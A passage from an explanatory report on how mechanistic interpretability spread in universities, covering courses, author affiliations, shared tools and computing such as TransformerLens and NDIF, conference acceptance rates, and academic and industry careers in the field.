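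More courses followed in the autumn of 2025. In Saarland University's *Implementing Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2025), students learned one method a week and then did a small project. In Carcassi's *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models* (2025) at the University of Amsterdam, students in a logic programme had a first week of lectures and presentations, then worked in groups to apply existing software libraries. At Boston University, Aaron Mueller, a former postdoc of Bau's, taught a research seminar with a long waiting list. Students led most of the sessions and wrote up a project in the format of a NeurIPS paper. Mueller told them that turning it into a real publication was feasible but could take a lot of work.

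Geva and Gottesman ran a graduate course at Tel Aviv, *Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025), in the style of a research group. Students read papers every week, discussed them in assigned roles and did programming exercises. The reading list is relevant to the complaint that newcomers don't know the older literature, since 20 of its 22 main papers date from 2022 or later. The other two are Geva's own paper on feed-forward layers and Hewitt and Manning's 2019 probe for syntax trees. Geva comes from the older community and knows its work, but a course on current methods has little room for history. Mueller's course covered more of it, starting with a reading from 1986 and moving on to saliency maps and the old debate over whether attention explains anything. How much new students know of the older work may depend largely on which of these courses they take.

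Northeastern's spring 2026 course was the most directly aimed at publication, with a stated target of a paper at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML. Each team had a PhD student from another discipline, one or more graduate students in computer science or machine learning, and a mentor from Bau's lab (Northeastern University, 2026). The teams studied how language models encode a concept from the outside discipline. A legal scholar might choose negligence, for example.

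Teams pitched their concept in the second week of January and had to submit their final paper by 22 April. On Tuesdays they learned a method, and on Thursdays they presented their findings, often from applying that method. They moved from reading a model's intermediate predictions to steering its behaviour, then to activation patching, probes and circuits. In the last month they learned how to write a paper, reviewed each other's drafts and gave five-minute talks on the question "why is your paper cool?" Even the outsiders needed linear algebra, probability and some deep learning to enrol.

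Any papers from this course came too late to affect the counts for 2022 to 2025. But the department must think newcomers to the topic can write a conference paper in one term, since it made that the goal of the course. The course could also add subjects that computer scientists would not have chosen.

Northeastern also offered a second course that spring, *Actionable Interpretability* (2026), on making these methods useful in practice, and Stanford began one called *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). At Columbia, Hewitt's PhD seminar, *Large Language Model Interpretability and Alignment*, combines the two subjects because, according to the course description, the best ways to align models still use "precious little" of what researchers have learned about the models' internals. The University of Utah lets people join its weekly seminar, *CS 7930*, without enrolling.

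Teaching of mechanistic interpretability appears to have grown rapidly, from a guest lecture in 2023 to dedicated courses at several universities by late 2025. This growth may be partly overstated, because recent courses are more likely to still have a working web page.

### Who writes the papers

The author lists of two large reviews give a limited picture of how far the field had spread. The January 2025 review of open problems had 29 authors. Nine gave a university affiliation, across seven universities, and most of the rest worked at companies or nonprofits. The survey that Barez and colleagues published in November 2026 had 27 authors, 18 of whom held posts at a total of 12 universities.

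The share of university authors rose from under a third to two thirds. This doesn't measure the whole field, because lead authors invite people they know. Seven of the 18 university authors were at Oxford, where Barez works. Without them, 11 of the remaining 20 authors still had a university post. Only two people, Geva and Stella Biderman of the nonprofit EleutherAI, were authors of both reviews, and only MIT and Tel Aviv appear on both lists. Together, the reviews have authors from 17 universities, so at least that many had someone active in the field.

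The grant-funded project that classified AI safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS provides evidence on a larger scale. It also searched the papers' full text, including affiliations and acknowledgements, for safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked each match to separate real connections from passing mentions.

The project could retrieve the text of 954 safety papers from 2026, and 150 of them (16%) had a connection of this kind. For all earlier years together, the share was about a third, based on the project's rounded totals. In 2019 it was five papers out of nine, which is too few to be a useful baseline. Dedicated safety organisations published more each year, but papers without a known connection rose from 4 in 2019 to 804 in 2026, about 85% of the total increase.

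The figure of 150 is a lower bound. The search covered only organisations on the project's own list, and only each paper's first page and the start of its acknowledgements, so it would miss a mentor thanked deep in an appendix. The project estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the figure to about 167, which hardly changes the result. Organisations missing from the list could matter more, but the number of connected papers would have to triple to reach half the total.

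A more serious limit is that these figures cover all AI safety papers, and the project did not publish a separate figure for interpretability. Interpretability's share of connected papers could well be higher, given how much safety funders and companies have invested in it.

"Outside" also does not mean "at a university". A university group's paper counts as connected if the group thanks Open Philanthropy in it. Authors thanked that funder in 120 papers across all years. A paper from a technology company not on the list counts as unconnected. Many papers also have mixed authorship. Google DeepMind researchers worked on 107 safety papers but led only 42, so people outside the company led most of them. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, was credited with leading the most papers, 48. The project credited papers to such programmes even when only the acknowledgements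 mentioned them, so some of the 48 may be by PhD students who did the work during a few months away from their universities.

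## Shared software and computing for studying large models

To study a model's internals, a university group needs a model whose activations it can read, software for changing them, and processors with enough memory to run the model. By 2023 all of this was cheap for small models, but for the largest open-weight models it cost more than most labs could afford. Bau and colleagues at Northeastern set up the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) so that researchers across the US could share the expense. Cheap tools may have contributed to the field's growth at universities, but much of that growth came before most researchers could use NDIF.

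### Why neither a chatbot nor a download is enough

Commercial services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini take in text and return text, and NDIF's *The Fabric* points out that their users can't see or change the computations in between. Behavioural methods don't need this access, but to show that an induction head is responsible for completing "ABABA", a researcher has to switch the head off and run the model again, which these services don't allow. The companies keep their weights secret. In Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence*, Bau adds that they also leave the intermediate computations inside the computer for efficiency.

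Open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 remove this obstacle, because researchers can download the weights and run the model themselves. The next problem is memory. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters (another word for weights), and each normally takes up two bytes:

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 billion bytes = 810 GB

Neural networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs). Well-equipped labs in these years used the A100 and H100, which have up to 80 GB of memory each. The model's weights alone exceed the 800 GB that ten of these GPUs hold, so they need at least eleven. The same calculation for other models shows how quickly the requirement grows.

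| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | 80 GB GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 0.25 GB | 1 (or a laptop) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.6 billion | 141 GB | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 |
| A model with a trillion parameters | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 25 |

These are minimums, because the activations need memory too. A typical server holds eight GPUs, so a lab would have to split the 405B model across at least two servers and adapt its experiment to work on the split model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes going beyond 70 billion parameters as a leap in both complexity and cost. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) puts the practical limit for most academics at about 100 billion.

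Researchers can save memory by rounding the weights. At half a byte per weight, the 405B model would take up about 203 GB and fit on three GPUs. But rounding also alters the activations that researchers want to study.

### Cheap tools for small models

GPT-2 small runs on a laptop, but in 2022 there was little public software for looking inside it. Anthropic's interpretability team had an internal tool for this called Garcon. Nanda had worked on that team, and when he left to do independent research, he was frustrated to have nothing similar. In August 2022 he created TransformerLens, a free library modelled partly on Garcon.

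With TransformerLens, a student can save the activations from a model's run with one command and add functions that edit or remove them. Without such a library, the student has to find the place in the model's code where, say, an attention head produces its output, and write a "hook", a function that runs whenever the model reaches that place. Different models arrange their code differently, so the student may have to repeat this for each one. Tutorials written for the library teach beginners to find induction heads and to replicate the circuit for identifying indirect objects.

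Nanda also used the TransformerLens documentation to recruit people to the field. He wrote that the field did not need large models or much computing, and that people could solve many important problems with a small model in a Colab notebook, which runs in a web browser. Early papers supported this. Gurnee and colleagues used the library to look for neurons that detect French, and Nanda and colleagues used it to study modular addition.

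By May 2024 the library had 954 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLens*. Stars are public bookmarks, so they indicate interest, not regular use. The library originally supported models built like GPT-2, and its third version supports more than 9,000 models.

TransformerLens made existing models easier to study, but some questions require models trained for the purpose. To find out when induction heads form, for example, a researcher needs copies of a model from many stages of training. Biderman and colleagues presented Pythia, a family of open models made for such questions, at ICML in July 2023. Its models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 saved copies of each from different points in training. A student can compare these copies without paying to train a model.

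Sparse autoencoders brought back the problem of cost. An autoencoder takes the activations x at one location in a model, a list of n numbers, and computes a longer list f of M feature values. It then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are weights that the autoencoder learns, and x̂ is the rebuilt list. The function σ keeps f sparse by setting small values to zero. In the version that Google DeepMind used for its public release, each feature has its own learned threshold, and σ removes any value below it. Training reduces the following quantity:

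‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of nonzero values in f)

The first term is large when the rebuilt activations are inaccurate, and the second when too many features are active. The researcher chooses λ to balance the two.

Each location in a model needs its own autoencoder, which learns from billions of examples. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained a comprehensive set for Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. The set, which Google DeepMind released on 31 July 2024, has autoencoders of two sizes for each of three locations in every layer of two models, one with 26 layers and one with 42. That makes 408 autoencoders, or more than 2,000 with a few extra ones and the variants that use different values of λ.

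Many labs could train one autoencoder. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's older AI chips could process a batch of 4,096 examples in 45 milliseconds when training an autoencoder with about 131,000 features. At that speed, 8 billion examples take about a day. Training the 126 autoencoders of this size for the 42-layer model would take the same eight chips about four months, even with only one value of λ.

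The whole project used over a fifth as much computing as training GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model. The researchers also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, enough to fill some 22,500 one-terabyte drives, because this took far less computing than running the models again for each autoencoder. They said such computing and storage requirements had limited research outside industry. A student who downloads a finished autoencoder avoids these requirements and can start by studying whether its features are meaningful or what they do in a circuit.

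In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for all sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (Google DeepMind, 2025). Producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data. Yet the Google DeepMind team said in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority. University researchers who rely on these releases therefore depend on which models the company chooses and on its willingness to keep paying.

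### What happens when someone runs an experiment on NDIF

Gemma Scope 2 covers models only up to 27 billion parameters, and neither it nor TransformerLens provides GPUs. NDIF provides them by keeping large models loaded on shared machines. Researchers write their experiments with a free library called NNsight and send them to NDIF to run. NNsight extends PyTorch, the software that most researchers already use to build neural networks.

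Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate this with an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. They give the model the prompt "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one feed-forward layer to 10. The change makes the model invert the meaning of its output, so that it produces "lie", for instance, instead of "truth". On NDIF, the experiment goes through these steps:

1. The researcher names the model, and NNsight downloads a description of it. The description gives the shape of every part but contains no weights, so it fits easily on a laptop.
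2. The researcher writes the experiment in a marked block of code called a tracing context. One line sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10 at the last token of the prompt. Another marks the model's output with `.save()`. Nothing runs yet, because NNsight only records the instructions and uses placeholders for the values that the model has still to compute.
3. At the end of the block, NNsight has an intervention graph, which is a complete plan of the experiment and of where it connects to the model.
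4. Because the researcher has added `remote=True`, NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a small text file.
5. NDIF puts the request in a queue for a copy of the model that is already in memory. When its turn comes, the model runs as far as the chosen layer, the server changes the three neurons, and the run continues with the new values.
6. NDIF returns the values that the researcher marked with `.save()` and discards the rest. The laptop finds the token with the highest score and prints it.

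The graph has an exact definition. The model's own computation consists of a set of values V and a set of operations A, while the experiment has its own values V′ and operations A′. A getter connects a value in the model to an operation in the experiment, and a setter connects a value in the experiment to an operation in the model:

getters ⊆ V × A′

setters ⊆ V′ × A

In the example, a getter passes a list of neuron values to the experiment, which changes three of them, and a setter passes the altered list back. Another getter retrieves the final output. The connections must not form a loop. For instance, an experiment can't use a value from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 10.

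Changing the three neurons takes three lines of code in NNsight and six in ordinary PyTorch. A greater advantage is that the experiment does not depend on where the model runs. A student can develop a method on a small model at home, then change the model's name and send almost the same code to NDIF.

Users can share one copy of a model because a graph alters only one user's run and leaves the stored weights unchanged. Anthropic's Garcon, by contrast, let researchers run arbitrary code on a model, so two people could not safely use the same copy and each needed a separate one, which was very expensive.

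In the version of NDIF that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested, people using the same copy of a model still had to take turns. The team simulated up to 100 users sending small requests at once to Llama 3.1 8B on a single GPU. The median waiting time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users and became less predictable. The developers planned to combine several people's requests in one run. In June 2025, NDIF (2025) announced a version of NNsight without the placeholders, in which users could run any code inside the tracing context.

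### Speed compared with a cluster and with Petals

Many universities have a computing cluster, where a researcher reserves one or more GPUs for exclusive use and loads a model onto them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared this with NDIF by timing activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences from the indirect-object task. The table shows some of their results in seconds, including several for OPT, an older family of open models from Meta.

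| Model | Cluster: loading | Cluster: one patching run | NDIF: set-up | NDIF: one patching run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 2.37 |

For a single run, NDIF saves a lot of time on large models because they are already loaded. The patching was slower on NDIF for every model in the table, since requests and results had to travel over a network. With OPT 66B, NDIF saves about 23 seconds at the start but takes 0.85 seconds longer on each run, so the cluster takes less total time after 28 runs. With Llama 3.1 70B, the cluster takes less total time after 114 runs.

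A study with thousands of patching runs would therefore finish sooner on a cluster, if the researchers had one big enough. NNsight can reduce the delay by sending many runs in one request. The timings leave out time spent waiting for a cluster to assign GPUs or for other NDIF users to finish. The timings suggest that speed is a minor benefit of NDIF for anyone with good hardware, and that NDIF matters most to people who couldn't otherwise run the model.

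Petals, an earlier system, splits a large model among volunteers, who each host a few layers, and a user's request passes from one volunteer to the next. To intervene on an activation, users have to download it, change it on their own computer and send it back. NDIF makes the change on the server and can also compute the final measurement there, so users don't need to download the activations. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran both systems on the same type of GPU and found that they were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction, but that NDIF was much faster at activation patching.

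### From a federal grant to a public service

In May 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, which reproduces the federal record, gives the end date as April 2028. NSF committed $1.6 million at the start and had committed $6.2 million by August 2025. The grant also pays for training, in partnership with a network of 63 universities and colleges that promotes technology in the public interest.

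NDIF took time to reach the public. The supercomputer in Illinois that was to run it had not fully launched when NSF announced the grant, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. In late 2024 the team offered researchers free access to Llama 3.1 405B in exchange for testing the system, with applications due by 31 December. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR in April 2025. That October the team opened a test version of Workbench, a website where people can run experiments on a 405B model without writing code.

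By 2026 anyone could install NNsight and register for a free key, according to NDIF's *Get Started*. The NSF-funded machines are for researchers and students with a US affiliation or collaborator, but people outside the US can run NNsight on their own hardware.

In mid-2026 NDIF offered Llama 3.1 in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion. Its hardware was one server with eight H200 GPUs, plus 24 older A40s. Each H200 has 141 GB of memory, so that one server can hold the 405B model, which takes up 810 GB. NDIF's site marked the two smaller models "hot" and the two larger ones "warm", which probably means that the larger ones weren't always loaded. If so, the first person to request one has to wait for it to load.

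At that point NDIF counted more than 110 published papers that had used the service or NNsight. Another page on NDIF's website lists 32 papers under "Research Using NDIF". The shorter list may exclude papers whose authors ran NNsight on their own machines, or it may be incomplete. NDIF does not appear to have published how many people run experiments on its GPUs. Its online chat group had over 1,200 members, but many of them may only read the messages. Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories* lists NNsight with 951 GitHub stars by summer 2026, about as many as TransformerLens had two years earlier.

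NDIF offers only open-weight models, so the strongest commercial ones remain closed to most academics. Bau's 2024 memo suggests that a company could let outsiders send experiments to a closed model through the same kind of interface, without giving them the weights. The company could also limit how much data leaves the server, so that copying the model would take all the users' bandwidth for many months. This would be a compromise between secrecy and full release, which a company can't undo, but companies would have to agree to it.

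### A European version

The restriction on NDIF's machines left most European researchers without a similar service. In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) argue that Europe's large public supercomputers, including LUMI in Finland and MareNostrum 5 in Spain, don't suit short, interactive experiments on a model that is already loaded. They built a European Deep Inference Fabric as part of a master's programme at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, using NDIF's software and advice from its team.

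One team's main server had eight GPUs with 48 GB each, which is too little memory for a 405B model. The team used five GPUs for a 70B version of DeepSeek R1, two for an 8B version and one for GPT-2 small. The software couldn't put two models on the same GPU, so GPT-2 small took up a whole GPU even though the model's weights need at most 1% of its memory.

The team also tried the system on a university supercomputer in Erlangen. Jobs there end after a fixed time, but a service like NDIF has to run continuously. The supercomputer also did not allow Docker, the packaging software NDIF relies on, because Docker requires administrator rights. Spare time on an existing machine is therefore not enough to run such a service, at least without substantial rewriting of the software.

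The pilot ran from 12 May to 25 June 2025. Twenty-nine people applied and 16 took part, from seven countries. Use rose from a few requests a day to more than 700 on one day in late June. Participants often used activation patching and the logit lens, a way of reading a model's intermediate predictions. Some waited up to half an hour to download activations, and models occasionally froze.

About half of the respondents estimated that the service had saved them 10% to 30% of their time. A third said 30% to 50%, and one person said more. These proportions would fit a total of just six people (three, two and one), and the team admits that few replied. The estimates are encouraging but weak evidence, particularly as people who liked the service were probably more willing to answer.

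### Why so many papers use small models

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that academics need shared infrastructure because interpretability research has fallen behind the models that matter most. To measure the gap, they started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of interpretability. They removed surveys, papers without experiments, papers from before 2019, and papers that studied only closed models, custom models or networks other than transformers, which left 184 papers. For each paper, they recorded the largest open-weight model it studied and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%.

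Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored 40% or more, even though much better open models had become available. In 2019 and 2020, the median newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues infer that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the problem.

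The figures have some weaknesses. Scores for some older models were missing, so the team estimated them from models of similar size. All the papers come from the reference list of one review, which may over-represent well-known studies of well-known models. The research for a paper from spring 2023 probably began before the better models came out. The team was also building NDIF, so they had a reason to prefer an explanation that showed a need for it.

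Mistral 7B, an open model from September 2023, scores about 60% on MMLU, and its weights take up around 15 GB. By the end of that year, any lab with one good GPU could have studied a model that scored well above 40%. A lack of GPUs therefore can't fully explain why some researchers studied only models below that mark, at least in the later part of the period.

One likely reason is that small models are easier to analyse. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so switching off each one in turn takes 144 runs, compared with 16,128 for Llama 3.1 405B. Testing every pair of heads, as a researcher might to find a circuit like the one for induction, takes about 10,000 runs in the small model and 130 million in the large one. NDIF makes each run possible, but researchers still have to carry out the runs and interpret the results.

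Habit and convenience probably matter too. Wang and colleagues worked out the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, so anyone with a new method for finding circuits can test it there against a known answer. The beginners' tutorials use the same model. Gemma Scope may have a similar effect by drawing people to Gemma 2. All 184 papers were prominent enough for a review to cite them, so using a small model evidently didn't prevent recognition, though it may have affected how useful the work was to AI safety.

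The European pilot was a small test of which models researchers use when a larger one is free. The organisers had picked people who said they needed a lot of computing, but the participants mostly used GPT-2 and the 8B model, and only occasionally the 70B one. This suggests that many interpretability researchers would choose small models anyway. However, the participants might have chosen differently with more time and a more reliable system. The pilot lasted only six weeks, and models spread over several GPUs sometimes crashed, which must have discouraged people from using the largest.

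### Whether the infrastructure caused the growth

NDIF came too late to explain the field's early growth. The number of conference papers with the field's name as a keyword doubled between 2023 and 2024, and the first workshop at ICML took place, before the pilot with Llama 3.1 405B had finished taking applications. A small group of testers did use NDIF earlier. According to Ecosyste.ms' *National Deep Inference Fabric*, the public record of its server code starts in July 2023, ten months before the grant.

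Most of the jump to 100 papers in 2025 also looks too early to have come from the pilot. Papers were due by the start of October 2024 for ICLR 2025 and by the end of January 2025 for ICML. Only the NeurIPS deadline, in May, left the pilot's participants much time to do a study and write it up.

NDIF counted about 110 papers that used NDIF or NNsight, which had appeared over several years. Even if they had all come out in 2025, they would equal only about a sixth of the 657 preprints counted for that year, which limits how much NDIF could have contributed. The comparison is rough because some authors may not have told NDIF about their papers, and some of those who did would have found another way to do the work.

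TransformerLens is a better candidate, because it appeared a few months before the first wave of conference papers and several of those papers used it. It also suited people with little money. Still, Nanda wrote it because he was already doing this research and lacked the tools. Bau's lab had been studying model internals for years when it began work on NDIF. In both cases interest came first, and the tools made it easier for others to join. The dates fit this account, but we can't tell from them how many people would have joined without the tools.

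A shortage of computing may have helped the field, because a PhD student with one GPU could not train a model to compete with a company's but could study the internals of GPT-2 and publish the result. Many academics lacked the hardware they wanted. NSF's wider programme for sharing AI resources, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, received requests for nearly 100 million GPU hours in its first year, according to OpenMined's *One Year In*. That would keep about 11,400 GPUs running day and night for a year. Most of the active users were graduate students. The programme covers every use of AI, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* gives examples that range from crop pests to cancer treatment, so the requests are weak evidence of demand for interpretability research in particular.

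## Whether students and faculty could build careers on it

A PhD student with one GPU could study GPT-2, but students also need publications, a supervisor who approves of the topic and a job afterwards. In 2023 Hobbhahn and Chan thought mechanistic interpretability suited academic venues better than other safety work. If they were right, the topic may have earned researchers the usual academic rewards whether or not it made AI safer or their colleagues cared about safety.

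The idea that this gave academics a professionally safe way into AI safety combines five claims:

1. Good conferences accept the work.
2. Other researchers cite it.
3. It leads to jobs, both in AI safety and elsewhere.
4. A supervisor with no interest in safety can support it.
5. These advantages drew in people who would otherwise have avoided safety research.

The fifth claim could be false even if the first four are true. A student who took up interpretability out of curiosity still benefits if conferences and employers like the topic, but those benefits aren't why the student chose it.

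### The chance of getting a paper accepted

Nobody appears to have published the number of submissions on mechanistic interpretability, so the topic's acceptance rate can't be calculated from the number of accepted papers. Across all topics, ICLR accepted 32% of submissions in 2025 and 27% in 2026 (ICLR, 2026). In 2025, ICML accepted 27% (ICML, 2025) and NeurIPS accepted 24.5% (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025).

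ICLR is the best source for acceptance rates by topic because it is the only top machine learning conference that makes all its submissions public, as González-Márquez and Kobak (2024) point out in *Learning representations of learning representations*. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of rejected papers only if their authors agree, and few do. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) found public reviews for about 4,562 accepted papers from NeurIPS 2024 and only 268 rejected ones. An acceptance rate calculated from these papers would be 94%, although NeurIPS rejects most submissions.

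González-Márquez and Kobak mapped 24,445 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024, placing papers with similar abstracts close together and colouring each by the conference's decision. They saw no systematic differences in decisions between subfields. This is mildly reassuring for interpretability researchers, but a difference of a few percentage points would be hard to see on such a map.

Xu and colleagues used software to sort 50,289 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 by topic, then calculated each topic's acceptance rate. The rates ranged from 18.3% for papers on recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a way of representing 3D scenes. The overall rate was 30.4%. With 146 topics, a few will look unusual by chance, but 49 still differed from the overall rate after a standard correction for this, and 19 did after a stricter one. A student may therefore face noticeably better or worse odds of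 acceptance in one topic than in another.

They compare new topics with old ones but don't report interpretability separately. Their new topics had at most five submissions in 2023, at least 30 in 2025 and at least 50 in 2026. The table shows average acceptance rates for the ten fastest-growing new topics and for ten older topics that were shrinking or growing slowly. It also converts each rate p into the chance that a student with three papers gets at least one accepted, 1 − (1 − p)³, assuming the three decisions are independent.

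| Submissions to ICLR | Accepted, 2025 | At least one of three | Accepted, 2026 | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten fast-growing new topics | 40.5% | 79% | 32.5% | 69% |
| All topics | 32.2% | 69% | 28.5% | 63% |
| Ten older topics | 27.5% | 62% | 24.6% | 57% |

(The overall rate for 2026 is slightly higher than ICLR's own because Xu and colleagues leave out papers that were withdrawn before full review.)

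Mechanistic interpretability may well have met the definition of a new topic, since few accepted papers in 2023 had it as a keyword. If it did as well as these ten, a student who chose it over an average topic gained about ten percentage points in 2025 and six in 2026. But Xu and colleagues picked the ten for their growth between 2025 and 2026, which a student choosing a topic in 2023 could not have foreseen. People may also have rushed into those topics because papers on them had just done well.

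Crowding could lower these odds. ICLR received 68% more submissions in 2026 than in 2025 but accepted only 45% more papers, so the overall acceptance rate fell. There is less evidence that crowding within one area hurts that area in particular. Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between growth in submissions and change in acceptance rate across the broad subject areas that authors choose when they submit.

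Someone could estimate the acceptance rate for mechanistic interpretability papers by looking up the decision on each paper in Rigg's list of ICLR 2025 submissions. The result would probably be too high, because Rigg chose papers that looked interesting. A fair estimate would need every submission on the topic.

### Prizes and citations

Between 2023 and 2025, Bau had seven papers at ICLR, and the conference chose four of them for talks or spotlights. One of the talks, in 2025, was about circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders. That year Bau also won a Sloan Research Fellowship, a prestigious award for early-career academics. Reviewers and prize committees outside the field were evidently willing to reward interpretability, but Bau's lab is one of the field's most successful, so we can't infer from its record how an ordinary student would fare.

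Mosbach and colleagues' favourable citation figures mainly reflect the older NLP field. Nobody appears to have made a similar comparison for mechanistic papers, so we don't know whether a typical one is cited more or less than other machine learning papers of the same year.

### University jobs

Several people known for interpretability have become professors. Aaron Mueller went from Bau's lab to Boston University, and John Hewitt, who co-developed the 2019 probe for syntax trees, teaches at Columbia. Sarah Wiegreffe, co-author of *Mechanistic?*, has a lab at Maryland. Hewitt and Wiegreffe had both published on language models before the term "mechanistic interpretability" spread, so their careers are better evidence that researchers can build a career on interpretability in general than on the mechanistic kind.

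Adverts for permanent faculty posts that ask for interpretability by name are hard to find. One of the closest is the University of Michigan's *Psychology- Generative AI- Assistant/Associate Professor*, for a tenure-track job that starts in August 2027. The department wants someone who works on generative AI and cognitive science, a new area that compares how biological and artificial minds process information. An interpretability researcher could make a good case for the job, but so could a psychologist with no experience in the field. Departments often advertise by broad area, so they might still hire an interpretability researcher even if the advert doesn't mention interpretability.

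Temporary research posts name the topic more often. ELLIS's *Postdoc in Mechanistic Understanding of AI Reasoning at University of Copenhagen* (2026) advertises a two-year job. The University of Oxford's *Senior Researcher in Interpretability and AI Safety* (2026) offers one year, with a possible second, at £49,119 to £58,265. Oxford also offered a six-month contract for a more junior post on AI interpretability, with applications due in January 2026 and a yearly rate of £35,681 to £41,636.

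Universities also want technical staff with these skills. Stanford University's *Interpretability Research Engineer (1 Year Fixed Term)* post calls for a strong understanding of mechanistic interpretability techniques and the research literature. MIT's *Technical Associate I* post requires experience in interpretability and has funding until September 2027. DFKI, the German research centre where Ostermann and Skachkova taught their seminar, has advertised a doctoral post in mechanistic interpretability for safety.

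By 2026, universities were paying for this expertise, but mostly on short contracts. The adverts don't list how many people applied for each job. A postdoc can stay employed by moving from one such contract to the next, but still has to compete for a permanent post against people from every other part of machine learning.

### Company jobs

Companies pay far more than universities. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, an undated advert, gives a salary range of $315,000 to $560,000, before equity. At $1.30 to the pound, the minimum is about four times the maximum for Oxford's senior researcher. Anthropic requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, not a PhD. It prefers applicants with a strong research record in any field and some work on interpretability.

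There is some demand outside safety too. In June 2026 Radical Numerics, a company that builds AI models of genomes, advertised for a *Member of Technical Staff, Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), based in San Francisco or Tokyo. Of the three postdocs who have left Bau's lab so far, one is Mueller, one went to Anthropic, and one went to World Labs, an AI company not known for safety research.

Neel Nanda, who by 2025 led Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, also supervises trainees through the MATS fellowship programme. While recruiting a new group, he reported that in three years he had mentored 50 junior researchers through the programme and supervised more than 30 papers, 15 of which had appeared at top conferences. He also reported that seven former trainees were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies and two led teams at the UK government's AI Security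 Institute.

Those nine are 18% of the people he had mentored. The others may have had good jobs elsewhere or still been students, so this isn't a success rate. Nanda also chooses his trainees carefully, and they might have done well in another field. For the group he was recruiting in August 2025, applicants had to spend about 12 hours on a research problem of their choice. He planned to take around 32 of them for five weeks online and then keep about eight for 12 weeks in person.

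There were also few employers. In a guide for newcomers that he updated in September 2025, Nanda listed only six places to apply outside universities: Anthropic, OpenAI, his own team, the AI Security Institute, the nonprofit Transluce and the startup Goodfire. His team and the institute weren't hiring at the time.

Good company jobs reassure students, who can leave university and still use what they have learned, but university departments lose people who might have become supervisors. Companies can also outcompete the academics who stay. Anthropic describes its work as "big science", with one team on a few large projects, and few professors could match that scale. In April 2025 Bau gave a talk at Boston University titled "Studying Large-scale AI; Why Do this in Academia?"

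### Supervisors with other interests

A supervisor who doesn't care about AI risk may have other reasons to support the work. The Copenhagen job is part of an automatic fact-checking project funded by the European Research Council, a general science funder. Augenstein (2026), who holds the grant, wants the postdoc to use mechanistic interpretability to study how language models acquire, combine and reason over changing knowledge. The project would need explanations of what a model does even if nobody worried about advanced AI. Academic Jobs' *Research Position in Explainable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Healthcare* also particularly emphasizes mechanistic interpretability, because doctors must be able to rely on a model's predictions.

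Bau's notice to prospective students doesn't mention safety. The same research could easily suit different audiences. In January 2023 he spoke about editing a model's stored facts at Google, at the drug company AstraZeneca, at an MIT seminar on interpretability and to Harvard's AI alignment student group. Only the title of the Harvard talk mentions alignment.

A student would find it hard to interest a sceptical supervisor in a project on whether an AI system might deliberately deceive its developers, because the supervisor would first have to accept that the problem was real. By contrast, the supervisor only has to find language models interesting to see the point of a project on a circuit for identifying indirect objects.

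These examples show that academics can justify the topic without appealing to safety, but they don't show how often uninterested supervisors agree to it. A supervisor who does agree may not know the field well enough to help much. Nanda says a good mentor suggests problems, knows which comparisons reviewers will expect and notices when a result is an illusion. He advises students whose professors don't work on interpretability to look for interested PhD students at their own university, or to write to papers' first authors, who have more time than famous senior researchers.

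### Nanda's advice on PhDs and jobs

Nanda is probably the field's most prominent adviser to newcomers, but he isn't neutral. He runs a company team and a training scheme that compete with PhD programmes for the same people. He also has no PhD, thinks he would have been much less successful if he had tried to get one, and admits that this biases him.

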